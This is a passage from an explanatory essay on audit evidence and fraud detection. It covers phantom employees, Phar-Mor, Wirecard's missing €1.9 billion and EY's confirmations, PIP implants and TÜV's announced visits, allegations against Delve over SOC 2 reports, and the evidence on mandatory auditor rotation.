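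A thief with phantom employees on the payroll can evade a search for shared bank accounts by opening a second account or using a cousin's. The search also flags innocent people, because couples who work for the same employer may share an account. If a company has 50 couples who do, and one thief who has two phantom employees paid into the same account, the search will return 51 pairs, and somebody has to investigate each one.

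Comparing two of the client's files has the same weakness as a three-way match, because the thief may have written both. Comparing the files with outside records is harder for a thief to defeat. An auditor can check whether a tax number belongs to the person named, whether an address exists, and whether the name on a bank account matches the name on the invoice. Such checks exposed the fraud in the 34 personnel files in Arizona.

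The auditor can also trace a payment to its recipient by finding out who owns the account, who owns the company behind it and what that company did for the money. This would probably expose the fake cleaning company. But the auditor needs banks and suppliers to cooperate, and an ordinary auditor can't compel them to answer.

### Meeting the staff and counting the stock

The direct way to test for phantom employees is to ask to meet them. DoD OIG's *Employee Existence and Verification of Labor Charging Practices Audit*, a scenario for auditors from the inspector general of the US Department of Defense, shows that this test can be inconclusive. An auditor visits an aircraft parts maker with 73 employees at a single site and selects 24 to interview. Two of the 24 are missing, although the timekeeping system lists them as "on the clock". The manager goes into his office to try to reach them,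 then returns and says he has just remembered that they are away on a training course all week.

The scenario does not reveal whether the two employees exist. The inspector general advises the auditor to interview them later if practical, look at where they work, and review their personnel or security files and old timesheets. Interviewing them and seeing where they work are the better tests, since a thief could have forged the files and timesheets. If the company had exactly two phantom employees, a random sample of 24 would have had a 55% chance of including at least one, so an auditor who meets a third of the workforce could still miss both by chance.

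If a data search raises suspicions, Wood also suggests having someone from outside the payroll department hand out paper cheques in person, ask for identification, and investigate any cheques that nobody collects. This should catch an invented employee. It would miss a real person who does no work, such as the manager's nephew, because he can come in once a year and show his passport.

Any visit is a much weaker test if the client knows about it beforehand. Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001) describes Phar-Mor, an American chain of 300 drugstores whose executives hid losses for years by recording stock that did not exist. The auditors watched the stock count in only four stores and told the company months in advance which ones. Executives filled the shelves in those stores and assigned the imaginary stock to the other 296.

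Counting stock gives strong evidence, but the warning reduced *d* to about zero in the four stores, and the auditors did not examine the rest. If half the stores had false stock figures, surprise visits to four stores picked at random would have had a 94% chance of including at least one of those. The auditors would still have had to count carefully, because dishonest managers stack empty boxes, or follow auditors to see which items they count and then inflate the figures for the others.

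The Phar-Mor fraud caused losses of at least half a billion dollars and cost the audit firm over $300 million in civil judgments. It began to emerge when a travel agent received a Phar-Mor cheque for the expenses of a basketball league that the company's founder had started, and showed it to an investor. The ACFE found that surprise audits correlate with smaller, shorter frauds, which is consistent with this case.

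### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, announced on June 22, 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The company filed for insolvency within days. EY (Ernst & Young), one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had given it clean audit opinions for about a decade. The missing sum, unlike a fake cleaning bill, was far above materiality, so EY had a duty to look for this kind of fraud.

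Wirecard said it referred some of its merchants to partner companies abroad. These partners supposedly processed the merchants' card payments and owed Wirecard the fees, less a commission. They supposedly paid most of the money into escrow accounts, which a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services, managed as security against losses.

The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, based on Financial Times reporting, says that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check the balances directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's cash, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. A senior auditor at another firm called independent confirmation of bank balances "day-one training".

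EY denies breaking the rules. Christian Orth, its professional practice director in Germany, told a parliamentary committee that the auditors had gone years without asking for bank statements, but that the standards allowed them to rely on trustees. "There was a group of criminals that managed to deceive everyone," he said, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor*. EY has also cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. Its defence is partly reasonable, because letters from a trustee are a form of external confirmation. But the trustee, which Wirecard had hired, could only report secondhand what a bank held.

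EY nearly discovered the fraud in 2016 (The Irish Times, *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016*, 2023). EY wrote to Citadelle to confirm the balances, which Wirecard's accounts put at about €150 million. A Citadelle director replied in writing that the firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015.

On March 29, EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely get a second confirmation. The same day, Citadelle emailed Wirecard to confirm the €150 million, and later confirmed it to EY too. The test had produced the right answer, but EY took the contradiction to Wirecard, the company whose claim it was checking, which gave Wirecard a chance to fix it.

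Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive and the chief witness at the criminal trial, testified that in later years he made the false bank statements and confirmations himself. He passed them to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY. Singapore's police have charged Citadelle's director with 14 counts of falsifying documents.

### What KPMG could not verify

After the Financial Times published allegations about the partner business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest firms, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), published after six months of work, stated that KPMG could not confirm whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed.

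For about €1 billion of payments into the escrow accounts, KPMG had only the trustee's letters confirming the balances. The letters matched Wirecard's books because Wirecard had based its entries on them, recording each new balance as a single sum. KPMG wanted statements from the bank itself, but by then the trustee had ended its contract and, KPMG was told, no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries. KPMG did verify €85 million that the partners had paid directly to Wirecard companies, but it used statements from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned.

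Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and nearly everything came as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. When KPMG asked to see von Erffa's authorisation for a €50 million payment, he forged documents to satisfy the request, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He denied any part in the wider fraud.

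Meanwhile a new trustee had taken over, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG's staff visited the banks on March 4, 2020, and a branch employee told them that the balance at one of them was held for Wirecard. EY then supplied scans of written confirmations from both banks. KPMG still would not call the evidence reliable, because it wanted replies directly from the departments that normally handle such enquiries, and the pandemic had delayed those replies.

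A week after KPMG's report, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) told investors that the revenues were verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the balance confirmations as support. This was misleading, because KPMG could not establish whether the revenues were real, but it described fairly accurately the evidence that had satisfied the annual audits.

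### The banks' answer and the sanction

EY had meanwhile begun checking more thoroughly. It asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million in four instalments to prove that the accounts existed, but Wirecard kept postponing the payments. EY also spoke to the banks' top managers, who said the certificates were "spurious".

One of the banks, BDO Unibank, said that Wirecard was not a client and that the certificate carried forged signatures. BDO also said that one of its own marketing officers had fabricated it (Philstar, 2020). The president of the other bank, the Bank of the Philippine Islands, told reporters that a "very junior officer" appeared to have helped create the false document, according to Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*. The country's central bank said that none of the missing money had entered the Philippine financial system (Chanjaroen, 2020).

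The German parliament appointed a team of auditors to examine EY's files. Their report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), found that EY had studied the partner business intensively, so ignorance of the business was not the main problem. But the team also found that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. For 2018, EY appeared to have checked the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee.

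In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 over its 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest" (Reuters, *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal*, 2023). EY could keep its existing clients. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000 (Compliance Chief 360, *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*). The regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence (The Irish Times, *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work*, 2023).

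The courts are still dealing with Wirecard's collapse. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled a model case against EY inadmissible, and investors' lawyers plan to revive the lawsuits that were on hold until it was decided, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that a verdict on Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two co-defendants is due on January 14, 2027. Braun denies wrongdoing.

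### Controlling the confirmation

American rules on confirmation have since become stricter under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The PCAOB had kept finding problems in its inspections and had brought enforcement cases against auditors who lost control of the confirmation process (Federal Register, 2023). Some auditors had not considered checking who really sent the electronic replies they received (Jim Hamilton blog, 2023).

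The auditor must choose what to confirm, send the request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anybody else, the auditor must ask the sender to resend it. The auditor must also check the address on the request. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had its auditors write to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020).

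AS 2310 lists signs that somebody may have intercepted or altered a reply:

- it comes from a different address from the one on the request
- it has no signature or other identification
- it does not include the original request or email chain

An auditor who can't establish that a reply is reliable must find other evidence. An oral answer alone does not count as a reply, so under this rule the branch employee's assurance to KPMG would not have been a confirmation.

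For cash, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at records that a knowledgeable outside source keeps, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's secure website. For money that customers owe, but not for cash, the standard lets an auditor who has good reason to expect no replies to confirmation requests use other evidence instead, including outside documents that the company supplies.

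Many auditors send confirmations through an electronic service. They must now find out how the service prevents tampering and whether its safeguards work. They are not allowed to use the service if the company being audited could override those safeguards, perhaps because it owns part of the service.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the request is worded. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may provide better evidence, because a clerk can't sign it without looking up the balance, but fewer recipients may answer. A "negative" request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, so silence could mean agreement or an unopened letter. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

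These rules did not apply to Wirecard, which EY audited under German standards. Even if they had, they might not have forced EY to write to the bank, since an auditor could still have accepted the trustee as a knowledgeable outside source. But AS 2310 requires auditors to consider what they know about an outside party's motives and objectivity. The trustee should have failed that test, because it first denied holding €150 million and then confirmed that it did.

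### What deep testing costs, and who can defeat it

A deep test is not always the best use of an auditor's time. Under the formula, testing 1,080 payments with a *d* of 5% gives the same 15% chance of success as testing 60 with a *d* of 90%. If the deep test takes more than 18 times as long per payment, vouching seems more efficient. But if *d* is low because vouching catches only careless forgers, more vouching will never catch the careful ones, and the auditor needs a different test. It is probably best to run quick searches on the whole file, and to save visits and tracing for whatever the searches turn up and for a small random sample.

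KPMG's investigation was at the expensive extreme. KPMG went further than an annual audit by tracing chains of transactions back to their origin, but after six months it still could not settle whether the revenue was real. Few companies would pay for such an investigation every year. Deep testing also depends on people outside the company who have no obligation to help the auditor.

The most serious limit is collusion by outsiders. Suppose a confirmation exposes 90% of false balances when the outside party is honest, and none when it is helping the forger. If one forger in five has recruited such a helper, *d* falls to 72%. The fall may be greater for the largest frauds, since the people behind them have more money to offer and more reason to look for help. A trustee and junior staff at two banks supported Wirecard's false balances.

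An auditor can respond by choosing tests that a company could defeat only with more powerful accomplices. A junior bank officer could provide a certificate, but the banks' senior managers disowned it as soon as EY asked them. EY's request that the company transfer €440 million was a stronger test, because a company can easily forge a certificate for money it doesn't have but can't transfer that money. Even this test can fail if the company can borrow the money for a few days, so the auditor would also need to find out where it came from.

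## Safety and security certificates granted on documents

Audits based on documents are weak outside accounting too. In Europe, private firms certify medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. In the United States, accountants report on how well software companies protect their customers' data. Both kinds of certifier could test the product or system directly, but they can also do much of their work by reading what the company gives them. French courts have established the fraud behind the PIP breast implants, but Delve, an American compliance company, denies the allegations made against it in 2026.

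### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer whose breast implants went to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Before selling such implants in the European Union, a manufacturer hires a *notified body* rather than seeking approval from a government agency. A notified body is usually a private company that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification company.

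TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for buying materials, making implants and checking them. It also examined the design file, which described the implant and named the silicone gel it was supposed to contain. TÜV then visited the factory periodically to check whether PIP followed its own procedures. The Court of Justice of the European Union later recorded in its judgment that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined.

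PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel, mixed from industrial silicone, instead of the gel described in the design file. Before each TÜV visit, staff cleared away the containers of the silicone and the papers that mentioned it. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, admitted to police that he had told employees to deceive TÜV. A court in Marseille convicted him of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

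TÜV's visits and the stock counts at Phar-Mor both failed because they were announced in advance. Announced visits cause the same problem for inspectors of factory working conditions.

### What the purchase records would have shown

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices, according to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. An invoice for industrial silicone would have revealed the fraud, but PIP could hide those invoices. It would have had more trouble hiding how little approved gel it bought.

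Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with an average of 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices from the approved supplier add up to only 10 tonnes, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. To pass this check, the manufacturer would have to forge invoices for 20 tonnes and explain why its bank statements show no payments for them. The certifier could then ask the supplier how much it had sold.

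This still compares one record with another, but it is much stronger than matching an invoice to an order. The manufacturer can't change the weight of gel in 100,000 implants by editing a document, and the supplier keeps its own sales figures.

### The Schmitt ruling

Schmitt received her implants in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities found in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law had required TÜV to do.

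In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. The 1993 medical devices directive stated only that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits. According to Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the judges thought notified bodies should have some discretion over how they work, provided they act "with all due diligence".

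A certifier's duty becomes much heavier once there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law, and it must then take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. A financial auditor's duty to investigate documents similarly depends on signs that they are suspicious, so in both fields a company that hides its fraud well keeps the heavier duty from arising.

The judges added that certification exists to protect patients, but left each country's law to decide when a patient can claim damages from a certifier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other patients. PIP did deceive TÜV, as TÜV has maintained throughout, but the deception depended on PIP knowing when the auditors would arrive and what they would not ask to see.

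### Surprise visits, samples and rotation in EU law

The first change came in 2013, while Schmitt's case was still in the German courts. The European Commission issued a recommendation on how notified bodies should assess manufacturers, and acknowledged "the absence of established practice for unannounced audits". It advised notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every three years, with at least two auditors on site for at least a day. The auditors were to check a recently made device against the design file and compare the quantity of key materials with the quantity of finished products.

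A recommendation does not bind anybody. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted less than two months after the Schmitt ruling, turned much of this advice into law. It has applied since May 2021, with a longer transition for devices that already had certificates. For manufacturers certified on the basis of their quality system, the Regulation as adopted requires the notified body to:

- audit the manufacturer at least once a year
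- make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, on a schedule that the manufacturer does not know
- test a sample of devices from the factory or the market against the design file
- for the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the quantity of finished devices

The last check is the one that would have been most awkward for PIP.

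The Regulation also requires the notified body to rotate the members of its assessment team "at appropriate intervals". As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. This is a form of partner rotation, since the manufacturer can keep the same notified body for as long as it likes.

At PIP, surprise visits and sampling would probably have done more good than rotation. A new lead auditor who came by appointment would have toured the same tidied factory and read the same design file, while even the old auditor would have had a good chance of discovering the wrong gel by arriving unannounced and taking an implant for chemical analysis. The surprise visits are too infrequent, however. Lawmakers set the interval at five years, although the Commission had advised three, so a manufacturer that has just had a visit may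 reasonably expect not to have another for some time.

### SOC 2 reports

A company that stores its customers' records on another firm's software can rarely inspect how that firm protects them, so it asks for a *SOC 2 report* (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls). In the report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the firm's *controls*, the measures it uses to protect data, such as encrypting laptops or closing the accounts of people who leave. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports.

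People often call a SOC 2 report a certificate, but the AICPA objects to the term. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit. A report can cover one or more of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and the accurate processing of data, so two companies that both "have a SOC 2" may have had quite different things checked. Many buyers still treat the report as a simple pass.

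AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppose a software company has a rule that anyone who leaves must lose access to its systems within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the rule is suitable. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might also sample the people who left in the past six months and check when the company closed their accounts.

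Type 2 reports are therefore better evidence, but how much better depends on whether the accountant takes the closing dates from a screenshot supplied by the company or directly from the system. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, some tools connect to a client's systems and collect the evidence automatically, which saves the client from sending dozens of screenshots. But accountants quoted in the article worried that vendors who promise a report within weeks or even hours were pushing accounting firms to cut corners and take the client's word for too much.

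In the report, the company's management describes the system and states that the description is fair. The accountant chooses and performs the tests, then writes the results and the opinion. If someone else writes the accountant's part in advance, the report is no longer evidence that anyone did the tests.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous Substack account accused Delve of faking its clients' compliance, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc. The account's author, DeepDelver, claims in *Delve* (2026) to work for a former client and to have compared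 notes with people at other clients.

DeepDelver first alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence. DeepDelver describes a platform with minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten default risks, and three pretend security incidents for a training exercise. The client only had to click to accept them. DeepDelver's employer accepted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve itself filled in the evidence for some employees who had done none of the required training or checks.

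The second allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. The evidence is mainly a spreadsheet that was publicly accessible in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same awkward sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client had described its system. One entry, apparently a trial run, gave the company's name as "g" and still produced an independent auditor's report.

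The 259 Type 2 reports also had the same results. In every one, the auditor could not fully test certain controls because nothing had triggered them. No company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key people's roles or lost a customer during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about two in a million. At 99% each, it would still be only 7%.

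The third allegation is that the audit firms signed whatever Delve sent them. DeepDelver claims that two related firms, run from India behind American mailbox addresses, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. A director of one firm allegedly offered to arrange a SOC 2 audit and an audit against ISO 27001, an international security standard, for less than $2,000 in total. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 hours of work.

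Delve's price should also have worried a careful buyer. DeepDelver's employer was quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but eventually paid $6,000 for that, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to those specialists, they would have been paid $30 an hour.

Some of these allegations are better supported than others. The files are good evidence that much of the text came from a template, and identical results are harder to explain innocently than identical wording. But the files are drafts, and accountants do use standard language. DeepDelver answers that the final reports clients later published matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature. This makes it less likely that the auditors revised the text, but does not prove they did no testing. The claim that they checked nothing is an inference from the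 reports, the prices and the firms' addresses.

### Delve's reply and what is established

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly fake evidence consists of standard templates (IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). A timeline by Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report," and comparing itself to tax preparation software. The comparison would be fair if Delve only organised the client's evidence, but it does not cover the allegation that Delve also wrote the auditor's findings.

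In a video on April 3, the founders called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, The Tech reported. They blamed a malicious actor who they say bought access to the platform to take internal data. Delve offered its active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halted all automation that touched the auditors' work, according to a summary of its statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. A company might take these steps because the accusations are true, or because its customers need reassurance either way.

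The widely covered allegations against Delve were still unproven on May 21, as Chio (2026) pointed out in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2, but he was fair to Delve on this point. In an email reproduced by DeepDelver, Delve's chief executive acknowledged to clients that "human error" had exposed a document with customer information and links to draft audit reports, but assured them that their reports were valid. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which is not a finding of fraud.

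Meanwhile, the accounting profession has treated the general problem as real. In the February article, a month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained that some firms' reports were obviously templates and that any five would differ only in the client's logo. In Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026), the AICPA warned accountants about contracts that give a software vendor control, professional judgment or access to evidence.

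In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect one another's firms, what to do when they suspect this kind of work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers should often check about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The guidance does not name Delve, so it is not evidence against the company. Pawlicki stressed that most software companies hire credible accountants.

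The AICPA warned that a single file is often not enough to reveal the problem. In Dixon, the matching invoices and payments looked reassuring because they belonged to one city. When the risk assessments of five unrelated companies match word for word, the match is a warning sign, but a reader with only one company's report can't see it.

### The two cases compared

| | PIP | Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
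| Who wrote the evidence | The manufacturer | Delve, with the client's approval; Delve also wrote the auditor's conclusions |
| What a direct test would have taken | Two auditors for a day, and a laboratory test of the gel | A few hours checking laptops and asking for the documents behind the report |
| Who exposed the problem | French inspectors, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants | The sender of an anonymous email about the open spreadsheet, then former clients |

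The direct tests would have taken little effort compared with what depended on them. DeepDelver's employer, for example, received approval under HIPAA, the American law on health data, even though a few of its laptops had no disk encryption. If a company had 50 laptops and five were unencrypted, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. At 15 minutes per laptop, the check would take two and a half hours.

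TÜV sent auditors to the factory and PIP deceived them, so a better test would have improved their chance of discovering the fraud. But if DeepDelver is right, Delve's auditors barely looked, and adding a test to their instructions would have achieved little. That problem has more to do with who chooses and pays the auditor.

The certifier did not raise the alarm in either case. PIP's fraud came to light because implants broke inside patients, and a software company's false security claims may come to light when somebody steals the data. Some customers of DeepDelver's employer asked, without waiting for a breach, to see the penetration test itself, which the company had paid for but never received. The company lost several deals while it was stuck in these customers' security reviews.

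## Auditor rotation: the rules and the evidence

Lawmakers have repeatedly responded to accounting scandals by requiring companies to change auditors more often, rather than requiring auditors to test more. *Partner rotation* replaces only the individual who leads the audit, while *firm rotation* replaces the whole firm. Both mainly affect the auditor's willingness to report a problem, which is the second half of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

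### The American rules

The American accounting profession adopted partner rotation in 1978, with a limit of seven years. Congress shortened the limit to five years in 2002, after the frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it unlawful for a firm to audit a listed company if the lead partner has worked on that audit in each of the previous five financial years. The same limit applies to the partner who reviews the lead partner's work.

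The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) put this into practice by limiting partners to five or seven years with a client, depending on their role, with a possible exemption for small firms. According to Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011), lead and reviewing partners must then stay away from the client for five years, and partners with the seven-year limit must stay away for two.

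Congress considered firm rotation too, but accounting firms lobbied hard against it. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) describes what happened next. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, and the PCAOB dropped the project without making a formal proposal.

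The SEC plans to ease some of the audit rules that followed Enron, which could cost accounting firms more than $400 million in fees (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Most of that loss must come from changes to rules other than partner rotation, since a firm that changes its lead partner keeps the client and the fee.

### Europe, Italy and South Africa

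The European Union went further with Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Under the relevant article, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a firm may audit the same entity for at most ten years. Neither the firm nor any member of its network within the EU may then audit that entity for the next four years.

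Member states may shorten the ten-year limit. They may also let companies extend it to 20 years by inviting competing bids, or to 24 by hiring a second firm to audit jointly with the first. A regulator can add up to two more years in exceptional cases. If a company rehires its auditor after a break of less than four years, the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, adds together the years before and after the break.

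The Regulation also limits the main partners to seven years on a client's audit, followed by three years away from it. The firm must replace the other senior staff on the audit one at a time.

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, with a nine-year limit. Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic tried it briefly and then dropped it. South Africa's audit regulator published a firm rotation rule in 2017, and it took effect on April 1, 2023. Two months later the country's Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023). The court objected on the basis of the regulator's powers, because the rule prevented companies from appointing the firm they wanted and the regulator defended it by citing a general power to protect the public that it had not mentioned when it published the rule. Moonstone's *End of compulsory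 audit firm rotation rule ‘poses minimal threat’* explains that the judgment did not apply to individual auditors.

| Place | Limit for the lead partner | Limit for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years, then 5 away | None |
| European Union, standard rule | 7 years, then 3 away | 10 years, then 4 away |
| Netherlands | 5 years | 10 years, with no extensions |
| Italy, before the EU reform | 6 years from 2006, 7 from 2013 | 9 years |
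| China | 5 years | Only for financial institutions and state-owned enterprises |
| South Africa | Partner rotation since 2009 | None since the 2023 judgment |

### Why a new auditor might speak up

An auditor who has worked with the same managers for years may come to like and trust them, and may repeat last year's tests out of habit. European lawmakers call this the "familiarity threat". Partner rotation and firm rotation both address it.

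The auditor may also fear losing the client. Suppose an audit earns the firm $200,000 a year in profit. A firm that expects to keep the client for another 15 years has $3 million to lose by upsetting management. If a rotation rule gives it only two more years, it has $400,000 to lose, and in its final year it has no future profit from that client to lose.

At the start of a term, this argument is weaker than it looks. A firm in the first year of a ten-year term still has nine years of profit ahead, worth $1.8 million, so it has plenty of reason to please the client. Partner rotation doesn't reduce the firm's $3 million.

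The third argument is that a partner who expects a successor to look at the work may audit more carefully, because the successor could find anything the partner let pass and tell colleagues. Accountants call this the "embarrassment effect". The European Commission doubted that a partner would criticise a colleague in the same firm, which is one reason it wanted firm rotation as well.

### What a change costs

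Opponents of rotation answer that the old auditor takes a lot of knowledge about the client with it. A new firm has to learn how the business makes money, how its accounting systems work and where earlier mistakes occurred, and it may miss errors in the meantime. An auditor in the final years of its term also has little reason to keep learning about the client.

This objection seems strongest for complicated estimates, such as the value of a bank's loans, because an auditor needs years to understand a bank. It matters less for detecting a fake vendor, since an auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a cleaning company has an office.

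Changing firms also costs money. The company must run a competition and explain its business to the new auditor, which must recover its start-up costs from fewer years of fees. Large companies may also have few firms to choose from. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the market for large audits, and some of them may be ineligible because they already sell the company other services. Supporters of rotation hoped that more frequent competitions would let smaller firms in, while opponents expected the Big Four to swap clients among themselves.

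### Parmalat

The food company Parmalat had changed its audit firm, as Italian law required, before it collapsed in 2003. Grant Thornton's Italian arm audited the group through most of the 1990s, and Deloitte's Italian firm took over as the main auditor in 1999, when the nine-year limit ran out.

Grant Thornton continued to audit some of Parmalat's many subsidiaries. One was Bonlat Financing Corporation, a Cayman Islands company that the group's managers used to record assets that did not exist.

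Bonlat's 2002 accounts showed about €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America in New York. Grant Thornton accepted a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance, and Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's audit of Bonlat when it signed off the Parmalat group's accounts. In December 2003 Bank of America announced that the account did not exist and that the letter was a forgery. Parmalat entered insolvency proceedings within days.

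The rotation therefore put Deloitte in charge of the group audit but left the old firm auditing the subsidiary with the forged letter. Deloitte could have looked for itself but did not. The new auditor was of some use, but only after more than four years. In the autumn of 2003 Deloitte questioned Parmalat's investment of roughly €500 million in a Cayman Islands fund called Epicurum, and those doubts helped bring on the collapse.

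A stricter rule could have forced Parmalat to replace its subsidiaries' auditors too, which would have brought a new firm to Bonlat. But if that firm had accepted confirmations in the same way, it would probably have received the same forgery. EU rules may also still leave this gap open, because the four-year ban covers the audit of "the same public-interest entity", and that wording does not seem to stop the old firm from auditing an unlisted subsidiary in the Caribbean.

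From 2006, in response to the scandals at Enron and Parmalat, Italy limited the lead partner to six years, on top of the nine-year limit for the firm.

### What 128 studies found

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 found it beneficial, 41 found it harmful, 33 found no real effect, and 11 reached different conclusions about partner and firm rotation. Among the 92 studies that specifically examined audit quality, the results favored rotation in 32, went against it in 29, were neutral in 22 and were mixed in 9.

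A count like this gives a small opinion survey the same weight as an analysis of thousands of audits, so the near tie does not prove that rotation has no effect. Looking at which studies disagree is more useful.

Eighty of the 128 studies considered only firm rotation, and 52 of those came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States. Researchers there had no compulsory rotations to observe, so they mostly compared companies that had kept their auditor for a long time with companies that had not. They found better accounts and less fraud where the auditor had stayed longer.

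Comparisons of long and short auditor relationships are a poor guide to what a rotation rule would do. A well-run company has little reason to change its auditor, while a company that wants to hide something may dismiss one who asks questions. Long relationships would then be associated with honest accounts even if their length had no effect on honesty. Florio notes that the few experiments that simulated firm rotation did not find the harm these comparisons suggested.

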